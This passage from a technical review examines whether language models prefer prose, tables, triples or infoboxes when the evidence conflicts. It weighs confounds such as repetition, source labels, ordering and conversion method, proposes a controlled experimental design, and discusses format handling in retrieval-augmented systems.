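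The results are less consistent when a model has to find the tables itself. In *OfficeQA Pro*, Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 133 questions about an 89,000-page archive of US Treasury bulletins. They used one version of the archive with HTML tables and another with Markdown tables, whose nested headings were collapsed into labels such as "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total". Seven of the 11 models scored higher with HTML, three scored higher with Markdown, and GPT-5.1 scored the same with both.

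Opsahl-Ong and colleagues conclude that HTML performs slightly better, but three of its seven wins are by a single question. Markdown has the slightly higher average across models, 43.5% to 43.1%, mainly because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.6% with Markdown and 46.6% with HTML. Its successor, Opus 4.6, did slightly better with HTML. These agents also search the files and run calculations, so changing the markup could affect whether a search finds the right row as well as whether the model understands it.

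Results of other comparisons also depend on the task. *TQA-Bench* (2024) found JSON the worst of four formats for almost all models on questions that span several tables, while *SheetAgent* (2024) found it the best of four for an agent working with spreadsheets. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), scores with Markdown and HTML differed by at most 1.2 points on one set of financial questions and 4.7 on another.

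The way data is written out as text can still cause a model to misread it seriously. Ma and colleagues found gaps between two ways of writing out large tables that are wide enough to create a strong apparent preference.

### Tables against sentences

In *Same Content, Different Representations*, Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) turned parts of tables into sentences. GPT-4o suggested columns to convert and drafted sentence templates, which the researchers corrected and filled with the original values. In Brekke's table, for example, the columns for birthplace and year of birth might become a single column containing "Born in Stavanger in 1931". Three models answered 1,628 questions using each version of the tables.

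| Model | Original table | Table with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.4% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.2% | 36.7% |

All three did slightly worse with the sentences. If models followed whichever source they understood better, they would slightly prefer tables, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite. However, the test keeps the sentences inside a table and leaves the other columns unchanged, so it doesn't compare a table with ordinary prose. Many of the questions also require calculations across rows, whereas the conflict experiments usually ask for one fact.

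Which format models read better can also depend on the quality of the table. Zhang and colleagues report that sentences often helped models when the column headings were incomplete, because the sentences explained what the values meant. Table length affected accuracy more than format did. On tables of at least 100 rows, GPT-4o's accuracy was 28.9% with the original table and 27.1% with the sentences.

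*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested full prose alongside Markdown lists, plain lines without markup, and tables. A program generated facts about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures and wrote them in each format. Each table had one column for attributes and one for values, so it looked more like an infobox than a grid. In the recall task, the model had to find one stated fact about a named entity in a long document to answer questions such as "What is the name of the star in the Flasb system?" The task didn't involve conflicting claims or combining facts.

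All five models were 98% to 100% accurate in every format for documents of up to a nominal 64,000 tokens. Clear differences appeared only in longer documents. The next table shows the five cases that Eliav singles out.

| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain lines | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95% | 85% | 97% | 93% |
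| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 | 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 100% | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Eliav preregistered two possible orderings. In the first, tables would beat the other formats. The second appears in the paper in two versions, one with prose as the weakest format and one with plain lines as the weakest. None of these predictions fits the results, in which prose beats the table in two cases, loses in two and ties in one.

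The individual gaps are also uncertain. Each percentage comes from 20 questions asked three times, so Sonnet 5's 15-point advantage for tables over prose could come from as few as three questions. Some of the gaps reflect refusals rather than misreading. Three quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers with the longest Markdown document were statements that it didn't have enough information.

The results for shorter documents matter more for conflicts between sources, because two short pieces of evidence are far shorter than 64,000 tokens. In shorter documents, these models almost always find a single stated fact in any of the four formats. If they still favored one format in a conflict, a failure to find the answer would be a poor explanation.

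### Triples against prose

Early evidence suggested that triples are easier for models to use than prose. Dai and colleagues (2024) presented facts from Wikidata as shuffled triples, chains of linked triples, sentences made by fixed rules or fluent text written by a model. ChatGPT and two Vicuna models generally did best with the shuffled triples and worst with the fluent text. The model that wrote the fluent text may have introduced errors, so the researchers also tested human-written documents and found the advantage for triples described earlier.

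On those documents, accuracy was also higher with triples when a question required several steps. GPT-4 answered 25.3% of three-step questions correctly with triples and 17.7% with prose. But these questions also came from the triples, which gives the triples an advantage.

Later work also found an advantage for structured evidence. Eliav reports that *Talking with Tables* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2024) compared tables, knowledge graphs, JSON and two kinds of text, and that accuracy was about 40% higher in relative terms with tables than with ordinary text. Eliav cites *Format as a Prior*, by Liu and colleagues, as similar evidence and says it found that models favor tables most and prose least, but this reverses the paper's results. *Talking with Tables* also tested how well models use a format, while *Format as a Prior* tested which format they follow in a conflict.

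### Comparing comprehension with preference

Three models appear in both *TeleTables* and the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, so the two sets of results can be roughly compared. The next table gives each model's best accuracy on the telecom tables and the FPR for prose over tables expected at that accuracy if the model read prose perfectly.

| Model | Accuracy on telecom tables | Predicted FPR | Observed FPR |
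|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.6% | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.6% | 0.54 | 0.75 |

If misreading caused the preference, Llama-3.1-8B should favor prose much more than the two Qwen3 models. But Qwen3-32B, which reads tables best, has the strongest preference for prose. It answered every question correctly about telecom tables with at most five rows and four columns. Misreading could explain its FPR of 0.75 only if it failed on half of the tables that Liu and colleagues used, which seems very unlikely if those tables are mostly as small as their published examples.

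The comparison is limited because Ezzakri and colleagues got these accuracies on multiple-choice questions, with each table given in two or three kinds of markup at once, while Liu and colleagues used open questions and Wikipedia markup. Llama-3.1-8B's predicted and observed values match closely, but probably by coincidence, because one-row tables should be much easier than the telecom ones.

Triples show a similar mismatch. GPT-4's accuracy on the one-step questions in the study by Dai and colleagues would predict an FPR of 0.59 for triples over prose if the two conflicted. In the matched comparison by Liu and colleagues, models followed the triples in only about a third of their one-sided answers. This is weak evidence against the comprehension explanation for triples, because the matched comparison didn't include GPT-4 and used different sources.

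ConflictQA fits that explanation better. On its combined-source questions without a conflict, models were more accurate when the answer was in the triples than when it was in the passages. GPT-5.1's two accuracies predict an FPR of 0.63 for triples, close to the estimate of 0.64 from the single-source questions. For GPT-4o, the prediction is 0.64 and the estimate is 0.62. The formula overestimates Mistral-Large's preference for triples (0.64 against 0.56) and underestimates Qwen3-8B's (0.74 against 0.86).

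The combined-source questions are harder, so models probably miss the answer less often on the single-source ones. Still, difficulty finding a passing remark in a long passage could plausibly explain a good part of the preference for triples in ConflictQA.

Comprehension could also matter when a model can read both sources. A model may answer with 100% accuracy from either format alone but still extract the answer more readily from one of them. In a conflict, it might then accept the claim in that format. This difference wouldn't show up in accuracy, but it might show up in the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

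### Measuring both on the same items

A direct test would measure single-source accuracy and conflict choices on the same items with the same models. For Brekke, the experimenter would run four single-source prompts (Bergen in prose, Bergen in a table, Stavanger in prose and Stavanger in a table), then the four counterbalanced conflict prompts. If the model answered correctly from each source alone but still followed the prose in both versions of the conflict, failure to read the table would not explain its choice.

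The experimenter could also record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer in each single-source prompt. If that probability were the same for both formats and the model still favored prose in conflicts, a difference in ease of reading would be an unlikely cause.

The simulated-data study comes closest to testing this because it tested the same models with a single source and with conflicting sources, but it compares short summaries with lists of readings. For questions that either source can answer, Zhao and colleagues don't report accuracy with the triples alone or the passages alone. Liu and colleagues checked their conversions by hand, which shows that a person can find the key facts in them but not that each model can.

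Eliav measured something similar with the same collection of facts. Besides asking recall questions, Eliav gave the models false statements such as "The star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometers wide. Is that right?" when the document gave 412 thousand. The models rarely agreed, doing so in at most 5 of 60 answers for any combination of model, length and format. But the false claim was always in the user's question, so the models never had to choose between two documents in different formats. Adding a second document with the false value would turn this into a conflict test, and the recall questions already provide the single-source accuracy.

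## Separating format from length, repetition, source and order

A model that reads two formats equally well can still favor one for reasons unrelated to layout. Converting prose into a table usually shortens the evidence, removes repeated statements of the claim and leaves out the people quoted in the text. Each of these changes is a possible confound, meaning a difference between conditions, other than the one under study, that could explain the result.

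### Length and the number of facts

Longer evidence usually contains more facts, which might make a claim more persuasive. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini write tables, infoboxes and sets of triples with 4, 8 or 12 facts. When both sources were tables, the ten models followed the one with 12 facts in an average of 67% of one-sided answers. This preference was nearly as strong as the 73% preference for prose over tables in the main experiment.

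The structured formats also did better against prose when there were more facts. The next table gives the format preference ratio (FPR) for each format over prose, computed from the raw counts and averaged over the ten models (nine for tables with twelve facts).

| Format against prose | 4 entries | 8 entries | 12 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Table | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
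| Infobox | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Extra length without extra facts may matter less. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compares seven ways of writing out data from a knowledge graph, using six models and 125 questions. N-Triples, a verbose notation, averaged 2,383 tokens and prose averaged 644, yet both were among five formats with F1 scores between 0.580 and 0.589. But this test measured accuracy, not choices between conflicting claims. In a long prompt, a short source may also be at a disadvantage because it is short. *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) found that models have more trouble using a relevant passage when it is shorter, even after controlling for its position and for repetition of the answer.

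Liu and colleagues tried to hold content constant by comparing what they call "matched pairs", in which the prose and structured versions were meant to have identical entries. The models still favored prose, with an FPR over prose of 0.40 for tables, 0.34 for triples and 0.24 for infoboxes. This is the closest existing test of format alone, but the amounts of content may not have been equal. The results for triples and infoboxes are almost the same as those for four entries against the full text, while the result for tables is higher than the one for twelve facts. Liu and colleagues don't say how many entries the matched versions had or how they fitted the prose to them. If the prose kept all its detail and the tables had more facts than the infoboxes, the amount of content could explain why the models favored prose and why tables did best among the structured formats.

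Another of their tests damaged the layout but not the facts, by replacing brackets, colons and other separators with random characters or blanks, each with a probability of up to 90%. The counts show that the structured formats then lost a modest amount of ground to prose, although the researchers describe them as losing ground "sharply". Across Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and three Qwen3 models, the heaviest damage lowered the average share for tables from 41% to 36%, for infoboxes from 24% to 21% and for triples from 35% to 33%. By comparison, going from four triples to twelve moved the ten-model average by 14 points. Layout punctuation therefore seems to matter less than the amount of content, although a damaged table still doesn't read like prose.

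An experimenter can remove most of the length confound by presenting the same facts in every format. Token counts will still differ because markup adds tokens. A second version of the test could add neutral filler to the shorter source until the two are equally long.

### Repetition of the claim

In the examples that Liu and colleagues published, the news report about Marie-France de Rose calls her a member of the Parliament six times, from the headline to the last sentence. The researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to turn the claim into "one or more" triples, and the resulting set states it twice. The table, which comes from the scene in the Barcelona council building, states her position once.

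If repetition makes a claim more persuasive, prose and triples should both beat tables, even if layout has no effect. The main results show the same two-tier pattern. This explanation is an inference from a few examples and the conversion instructions, since Liu and colleagues didn't count how many times each claim was stated or vary that number.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert measured the effect of repetition directly in *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026). They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting records from 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities by changing one attribute at a time. For example, two records for a woman named Sarah Kim give the same profession and eye color but different dates of birth.

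Schuster and colleagues always presented both records as Markdown tables to exclude effects of text style, and they cite *Format as a Prior* as their reason. A difference in format therefore can't explain any preference they found.

They labeled the tables with fictional sources: a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. The model had to choose between the two conflicting values, marked A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter with the tables in both orders. Their measure is the change in probability when they add the source labels:

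```
source preference = P(A, with source labels) − P(A, without source labels)
```

All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one labeled "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall favored government most and newspapers second, ahead of ordinary people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

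Repetition reversed this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media evidence in three arrangements and measured how much each shifted the source preference.

| Social media evidence | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, both times from one user | 30.04 |
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.90 |
| One table that names two users | 6.17 |

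All 13 models favored the social media table's claim over the government's whenever the table appeared twice. When a single table named two users, they still favored the government's claim. Adding a second supporter made little difference unless the text was also repeated. A second copy from the same user had nearly as much effect as one from a different user.

An instruction to assess credibility and disregard "simple repetition" weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and also using a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government table and one with no source, this reduced the shift caused by repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55.

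These results make repetition a serious alternative to format as an explanation. A second copy moved the models by 30 points on average, with no change in format, facts or source. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, prose's average share against tables is 23 points above an even split. The two figures aren't in the same units, because one is based on probabilities and the other on counts of answers. But repetition can evidently produce an effect as large as the one Liu and colleagues attribute to format, and their prose sometimes repeats its claim much more than their tables do.

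The comparison is inexact because Schuster and colleagues repeated whole tables, while the news report restates one claim in different words. Naphade (2026) tested repetition with varied wording in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* by giving four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. The documents were either independent of each other or paraphrases of a single one. Paraphrases reversed more answers than independent documents did in every model, for example 76.5% versus 67.6% in DeepSeek-R1-8B and 69.8% versus 62.9% in Llama-3.1-70B.

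Paraphrases had a weaker advantage when the prompt already contained a document on each side, a setup closer to a format experiment. In that setup, additional independent documents influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on the smaller models. *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025) placed three incompatible claims in a long document and also found a strong bias toward repeated claims.

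The effect of repetition depends on the question. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that when an answer is repeated, some predictions change immediately, some change only after many repetitions, and some never change. Researchers therefore have to state the claim equally often in each format, because they can't correct for repetition by subtracting a standard amount. To compare the effects of format and repetition on the same questions, they could also vary both, stating the claim once or six times in prose and once or six times in a table.

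### Attributions, quotations and style

The news report about de Rose cites the European Parliament's website, the French foreign ministry and the European Commission, and quotes two politicians who praise her. The ten triples made from the report include none of these sources. Omitting them could make the converted evidence less persuasive, since a source label alone shifted the answers in the tests by Schuster and colleagues.

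This is also an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Wan and colleagues found that adding scientific references to a web page had little effect or a negative one. Schuster and colleagues' labels also identify who published a record, which may matter more than whom a text quotes. An experimenter can avoid the problem by leaving authorities out of both sources or putting the same kind of source label above each.

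Formats can also differ in how formal they sound. A table made from one of ConflictBank's novel-like scenes reads more like a reference work than the scene does. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that models trained on conflicting information learn more readily from formal texts with few spelling errors. They attribute this to the models' tendency to trust features that match most of the training data. Their finding concerns training, so it may not apply to evidence in a prompt. It would still be useful to know whether prose's lead over tables is the same size for news reports, encyclopedia entries and scenes.

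### Words shared with the question

ConflictBank's question about public office asks which position a person holds, and the first triple about de Rose nearly repeats it with the predicate "holds_position". The Barcelona scene calls her office "a role she had worked tirelessly to earn". A model that tends to accept evidence worded like the question would choose the triple over the scene, even if the triple format itself had no effect.

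Wan and colleagues found that relevance to the question had a large effect on which web page models believed, so differences in relevance between formats could be a substantial confound. They could also put a structured format at a disadvantage. Wikidata's code for "award received" is "wdt:P166". *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* compared seven formats and found that models did poorly when they had to infer what that code meant. A format that shows only the codes would look worse than prose because of the missing words rather than its structure.

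Schuster and colleagues control for this by using the same field names in both tables. A comparison of formats should use the same term for the relation in the prose, the column heading, the infobox field, the predicate and the question.

### Plausible claims, memory and counterbalancing

One of the two claims may be more believable before the model sees any evidence. Schuster and colleagues checked for this by presenting their tables without source labels. The models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so neither the original nor the altered values had much of an advantage overall, though one value could still have had a large advantage in individual pairs.

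A model can also favor a claim because it appeared in the training data. To limit this, Schuster and colleagues used fictional entities and removed altered names that matched a Wikipedia article. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using simulated risk data. Liu and colleagues' filter covers only the original claim, so the counterclaim might still have appeared in the training data.

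Counterbalancing removes the average effect of claim strength, whether it comes from memory or plausibility. Suppose an experimenter writes 100 questions about the birthplaces of invented engineers. For each engineer, claim A names a large city and claim B a small town. The model answers every question twice, with the formats swapped the second time, and accepts one of the two claims each time.

| Arrangement | Answers for claim A | Answers for claim B | Answers that follow the triples |
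|---|---|---|---|
| A in triples, B in prose | 70 | 30 | 70 of 100 |
| A in prose, B in triples | 80 | 20 | 20 of 100 |
| Both arrangements | 150 | 50 | 90 of 200 |

An experimenter who ran only the first arrangement would conclude that the model follows triples 70% of the time. Across both arrangements, it follows them 45% of the time, which is a slight preference for prose. The first arrangement hid this preference because the model also favors large cities, and that effect was stronger.

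Log-odds separate the two effects. The log-odds of a result with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and positive above it. Let c be the effect of claim A's strength and f the effect of putting a claim in triples instead of prose:

```
A in triples:  c + f = ln(70 / 30) = 0.85
A in prose:    c − f = ln(80 / 20) = 1.39

c = (0.85 + 1.39) / 2 =  1.12
f = (0.85 − 1.39) / 2 = −0.27
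```

The claim effect is about four times as large as the format effect and points in the opposite direction. If the two claims were equally strong, c would be zero, and a format effect of −0.27 would lead the model to choose the claim in triples 43% of the time. The simple average of 45% is closer to 50% because many of the claim pairs are so unevenly matched that changing the format can't change the answer.

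A hundred questions are too few to establish an effect of this size with confidence. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about −0.59 to 0.06, which includes zero. An experimenter would need roughly 300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

### The order of the sources

The effect of position can look like a format preference if one format usually comes first. Researchers can't correct for this with a general rule because findings differ on which position has the advantage. Naphade found that Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting that answer came first, and Yang and colleagues also found a bias toward earlier evidence. Carletti and colleagues found a bias toward later evidence, as did Kurfalı and Östling. The studies used different models, questions and prompt lengths, any of which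 could explain the different results.

Randomizing the order or testing both orders stops position from favoring one format on average, but a strong position bias can still hide a format preference. A model that always repeats the second source will follow each format half the time if each comes second equally often. Schuster and colleagues found signs of this in their data, where models with a stronger position bias tended to have weaker source preferences (rank correlation of −0.4). Experimenters should therefore report the effect of order alongside the effect of format.

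### The models that convert and judge the evidence

In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-70B wrote the prose and GPT-4o-mini wrote everything else, so every comparison of prose with another format also compares two writers. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* found a strong preference for model-written passages over Wikipedia's. The writer could therefore plausibly affect the results, though no one has shown such a preference between these two models' writing. Comparisons among tables, infoboxes and triples don't have this problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all three.

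A simple control would be to have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the prose too, with the same instructions about which claim to emphasize. Templates would be a better control, because a program can put the same facts into every format without adding, dropping or embellishing anything.

Scoring can also favor a format. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, one of the seven formats was Cypher, a query language for graph databases. Cypher initially had the lowest score, 0.686, because the models cited evidence using the variable names and capitalized labels in their input, while the scoring program looked for a different form. The program may therefore have marked correct citations as wrong.

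Liu and colleagues did not show the sources to their judge, so the format of the sources could not directly influence its decisions. The judge also agreed almost perfectly with human labels, which makes judging errors a very unlikely explanation for their main result. A smaller study should check agreement separately for each format, because errors concentrated in one format might not be visible in an overall average.

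### Forced choice

A prompt that accepts only one answer can make a weak preference look strong. If a model assigns a probability of 51% to the prose claim on every question and always outputs the more probable answer, it will choose the prose claim every time, for an FPR of 1. Schuster and colleagues avoided this by recording probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues counted answers.

A forced choice also prevents a model from reporting the conflict. Schuster and colleagues reran their test of source types with a third option, "Can't be answered". Without source labels, the average probability of this option ranged from 0.2% in two of the OLMo 2 models to 59.4% in Qwen2.5-32B. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the sources in the same order, so the forced choice did not create that ranking. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Carletti and colleagues ran this kind of check for format.

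Removing a restriction on the answer may not be enough to make models mention a conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used a prompt that ended with "Answer with only the full name." When the researchers deleted that sentence, the models pointed out more contradictions but still missed a large majority of them. Deleting the request for a concise answer from Liu and colleagues' prompt might therefore not raise their dual coverage rate (DCR) much. A better test would explicitly invite the model to report both claims. It would also count refusals separately, because Eliav found that refusals can be mistaken for differences in how well models read a format.

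### A full experimental design

None of the three main conflict studies controls for all of these differences. The table shows how each one handled six of them.

| Possible confound | Liu and colleagues, main experiment | Zhao and colleagues, single-source questions | Carletti and colleagues, basic conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of evidence | Unequal | Unequal | Unequal |
| Strength of the claims | Random assignment | Formats swapped | Balanced outcomes |
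| Memory | Filter | No filter | Simulated data |
| Order | Random | Both orders | Both orders |
| Writer | Two models | Wikipedia editors and GPT-4o | Templates |
| Reporting both claims | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

A better experiment would start with invented subjects and a short list of facts about each. A program would insert the facts into fixed templates, with the same terms in every format. The prose about Hanne Brekke might read:

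```
Hanne Brekke has the birthplace Stavanger, the year of birth 1931
and the occupation bridge engineer.
```

The table, infobox and triples would contain the same three facts, labelled "birthplace", "year of birth" and "occupation". Each version would state the disputed claim once, with no quotations, sources or concluding remarks. The triples would still repeat her name on every line, as the format requires. A second prose version, with three sentences that each begin with her name, would test whether this repetition affects which claim the model accepts.

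Strict equivalence makes the sentence stilted. Natural prose would bring back differences in detail and emphasis, so the experimenter could add it as another condition but shouldn't use it in place of the controlled version.

With four formats, each question needs 41 prompts:

| Type of prompt | Number |
|---|---|
| Conflict in different formats (6 pairings × 2 assignments of the claims × 2 orders) | 24 |
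| Conflict in the same format (4 formats × 2 orders) | 8 |
| One source only (4 formats × 2 claims) | 8 |
| No source | 1 |

The single-source prompts test whether the model can read each format, and the prompt without a source tests whether it already favors an answer. The same-format conflicts provide a baseline for the DCR. In every conflict prompt, the experimenter should tell the model that it may report both claims if the sources disagree, and then sort the answers into four groups: claim A, claim B, both, and neither or a refusal. Running the conflicts again with a forced choice would show how much the option to report both claims affects the results, and the probabilities of the two answers would show how strongly the model prefers one.

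For each pairing of formats, a model of the one-sided answers extends the log-odds calculation to include order:

```
log-odds(answer follows claim A) = c + f × F + o × O

c = strength of claim A, estimated for each question
F = +1 if claim A is in the first-named format, −1 if it is in the other
O = +1 if claim A comes first, −1 if it comes second
```

The estimate of f measures the format effect, and the estimate of o measures the order effect. Adding an F × O term would show whether position helps one format more than the other, as it might if a model often fails to use a table unless it comes last.

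The analysis has to treat each question, rather than each answer, as the independent unit. Answers to 24 versions of the same conflict tend to be similar, so counting them as 24 separate observations would make the results look too certain. Even with the three contradiction pairs that Liu and colleagues made from each original claim, if all three always gave the same result, the true margin of error would be about 1.7 times the one calculated by counting them separately. A clustered bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their answers, and recalculating the effect each time. The spread of these recalculated effects gives the confidence interval.

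Once the basic version is running, the experimenter can add the confounds back one at a time, for example by stating the claim six times in the prose, adding a government source to the table or doubling the number of triples. If about 73% of one-sided answers still favored prose over tables with everything else equal, layout would be the best explanation for Liu and colleagues' result. If that share fell to about half and rose again only when the prose repeated its claim, repetition would be the better explanation.

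## What this means for retrieval-augmented systems

When a company's assistant retrieves information from documents, tables and a knowledge graph, the company's software determines the format in which each claim reaches the model. Suppose someone asks an engineering firm's assistant where Hanne Brekke was born. A biography in the archive gives Bergen, while a staff table in a scanned yearbook and the firm's knowledge graph both give Stavanger.

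### Where a system sets the format

A parser first turns a scanned yearbook into text and writes its tables in HTML, Markdown or another notation. In *OfficeQA Pro*, the choice between HTML and Markdown made only a modest difference to accuracy, and the better option depended on the model.

The system then cuts long documents into chunks. *TableRAG* (Yu, Jian and Chen, 2025) describes the usual practice of writing tables as Markdown and cutting them up along with the surrounding text. It uses chunks of 1,000 tokens with an overlap of 200. If Brekke is in the sixtieth row, her chunk may contain "Stavanger" without the column heading, and then the model can't tell whether she was born or worked there.

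An embedding model turns the question and every chunk into vectors, and the system retrieves the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. Yu and colleagues retrieve 30 chunks, which a second model cuts to three. With so few chunks left, the language model can easily receive only one of the two conflicting claims.

Many systems also convert structured data into plain strings. Min, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *UniHGKR*, did this for a collection of 10 million pieces of evidence. They put "is" between a table's headings and values, and commas between the parts of an infobox or triple. Under those rules, the evidence for Stavanger might look like this:

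```
Table:    Name is Hanne Brekke, Birthplace is Stavanger
Infobox:  Hanne Brekke, birthplace, Stavanger
Triple:   Hanne Brekke, place of birth, Stavanger
```

The infobox and the triple now differ only in the word they use for the relation, and the table reads almost like a sentence. Preferences that researchers measured with Wikipedia markup may not apply to a system like this.

Retrieval-augmented systems assemble the prompt as their last step. *HVM-GraphRAG* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the retrieved chunks into separate groups for text, tables and images. Grouping can tie a chunk's format to its position in the prompt, for example if the text always comes first.

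### Do retrievers favor a format?

No study seems to have directly tested whether a retriever ranks a claim in prose above a contradictory claim in a table, infobox or triple, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

In *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability*, Bhandari, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on many versions of the same tables, including CSV, HTML, JSON and versions with shuffled rows or columns. On one benchmark, the embedding model BGE-M3 ranked the right table first for 7.1% to 33.5% of questions, depending on the version. Averaging the vectors of all versions of a table generally beat using any single one, but requires embedding every table many times. A small correction network avoids most of that computation, but it narrowed BGE-M3's range only to 8.5–31.6%. For another retriever, SPLADE, it narrowed the range mostly by lowering the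 best result, from 33.1% to 19.7%.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, found much smaller differences. One of their retrievers ranked the right table first for 18.6% to 25.7% of questions, depending on which of six formats was used. Two of those formats wrote each row as a sentence. *TEmBed-T* (2026) compared CSV with Markdown and found neither better across tasks.

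The amount of content may matter more. When Tian and colleagues cut each row's sentence down to the values that identify the row, the share of questions with the right table in the top five fell from 80% to 70% for one retriever and from 77% to 63% for another. That would put a bare triple at a disadvantage. But *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports a bias toward short documents, which would help the triple.

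Prose may also have an advantage. *OmniRetrieval* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a shared embedding model favored sources that resemble the query in form, and most questions are sentences. In a loosely analogous result from *Chaos in the Text* (2026), retrievers for text and images scored relevant text above images of the same content. Prose is also more common, making up 58% of the collection that Min and colleagues built, compared with 22% for triples and about 10% each for tables and infoboxes.

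The claim itself can also affect retrieval. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) found that eight retrievers favored passages containing the answer they scored as more likely, even when the passages were otherwise identical. If a retriever scores Bergen as the more likely answer, the biography has an advantage in any format.

### One format, repaired tables and fewer duplicates

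The simplest response to format bias is to put all evidence into the same format, as Liu and colleagues recommend in *Format as a Prior*. Their results suggest that the choice of format matters. The next table gives the average dual coverage rate (DCR) across the ten models they tested when both sources had the same format. In the structured cases, one source had four facts and the other had twelve.

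| Format of both sources | Answers that report both claims |
|---|---|
| Triples | 53% |
| Infobox | 38% |
| Prose | 30% |
| Table | 29% |

The average for mixed formats was 13%, so putting all the evidence in any single format might help, and triples look best. This may be partly because triples are short and centered on the claim. Using one format does not even out the amount of evidence, however. When both sources were written as triples, the models still followed the source with twelve facts in 61% of the answers that took one side.

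Conversion can also lose information. Turning the biography into triples would probably remove its quotations, its references and any sign of doubt. Min and colleagues report that an earlier system lost some answers by turning all its structured data into prose. Fixed templates need less computation than a language model and can keep every value in a table, but they can't condense a biography.

Flattening also makes calculation harder. Calculating the average age of the firm's engineers requires every row, but a retriever may return only a few. Yu and colleagues instead load tables into a database and have the model write queries in SQL, a database language. With DeepSeek-V3, this raised accuracy on their benchmark of such questions from 35.9% to 44.9%. Baek and colleagues query each source in its own language and convert only the results to text. The search can then use the original structure,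 but the system first has to choose the right sources, which it did for only 66% of questions on average.

Automatic repair of malformed tables and triples takes little effort, but it probably won't change many choices between sources. Liu and colleagues also recommend it because, they say, models consistently favor well-formed input, but their counts show little such preference. When one of two sources in the same format had the heaviest damage to its separators, the models followed the intact one in 53% of one-sided answers for tables, 56% for infoboxes and 48% for triples.

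Keeping tables whole when splitting documents into chunks looks more valuable. In *Comparing Chunking and Embedding Strategies for Turkish RAG Systems* (2026), accuracy on table questions was 17.0 percentage points higher with chunks that followed the document's layout than with fixed-length chunks. On a document that was mostly text, the methods differed by at most 2.1 points. Layout-based chunks are larger, which makes prompts longer.

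Removing duplicates has stronger support, because repeating a table can reverse a model's preference between sources. Exact copies are easy to find, but recognizing that an infobox, a triple and a sentence all come from the same record is harder and requires matching entities and values, not just wording. The system should also preserve independent confirmation. If the yearbook and the knowledge graph got Brekke's birthplace from different records, their agreement is evidence for Stavanger, and the system could state the claim once and list both sources.

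### Detecting conflicts and reporting them

Equalizing attention raised the DCR in all three small models in that experiment, though only slightly in one, and barely changed which source the models preferred. It also requires access to a model's internals, which most commercial services don't offer, whereas conflict detection works with any model.

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks every pair of retrieved documents for contradictions before the model answers (ten pairs for five documents). A small classifier checks most pairs using their embeddings and passes uncertain cases to a language model. If the system finds a conflict, it uses the more credible source for factual disputes and the latest source for changes over time. For matters of opinion, it presents all sides.

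| Detector | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89.2% | Close to zero |
| Classifier and language model | 90.8% | 2.6 cents |
| Language model alone | 95.1% | 6.8 cents |

With the combined detector, the full system answered 68.9% of questions correctly on one benchmark, compared with 49.2% for ordinary retrieval. With a single prompt to find and resolve conflicts, the model reached 63.1%, so a team could get most of the gain without building a detector. Wang and colleagues worked with text passages, and their classifier might do worse on a sentence paired with a table, since embeddings can change with a table's notation.

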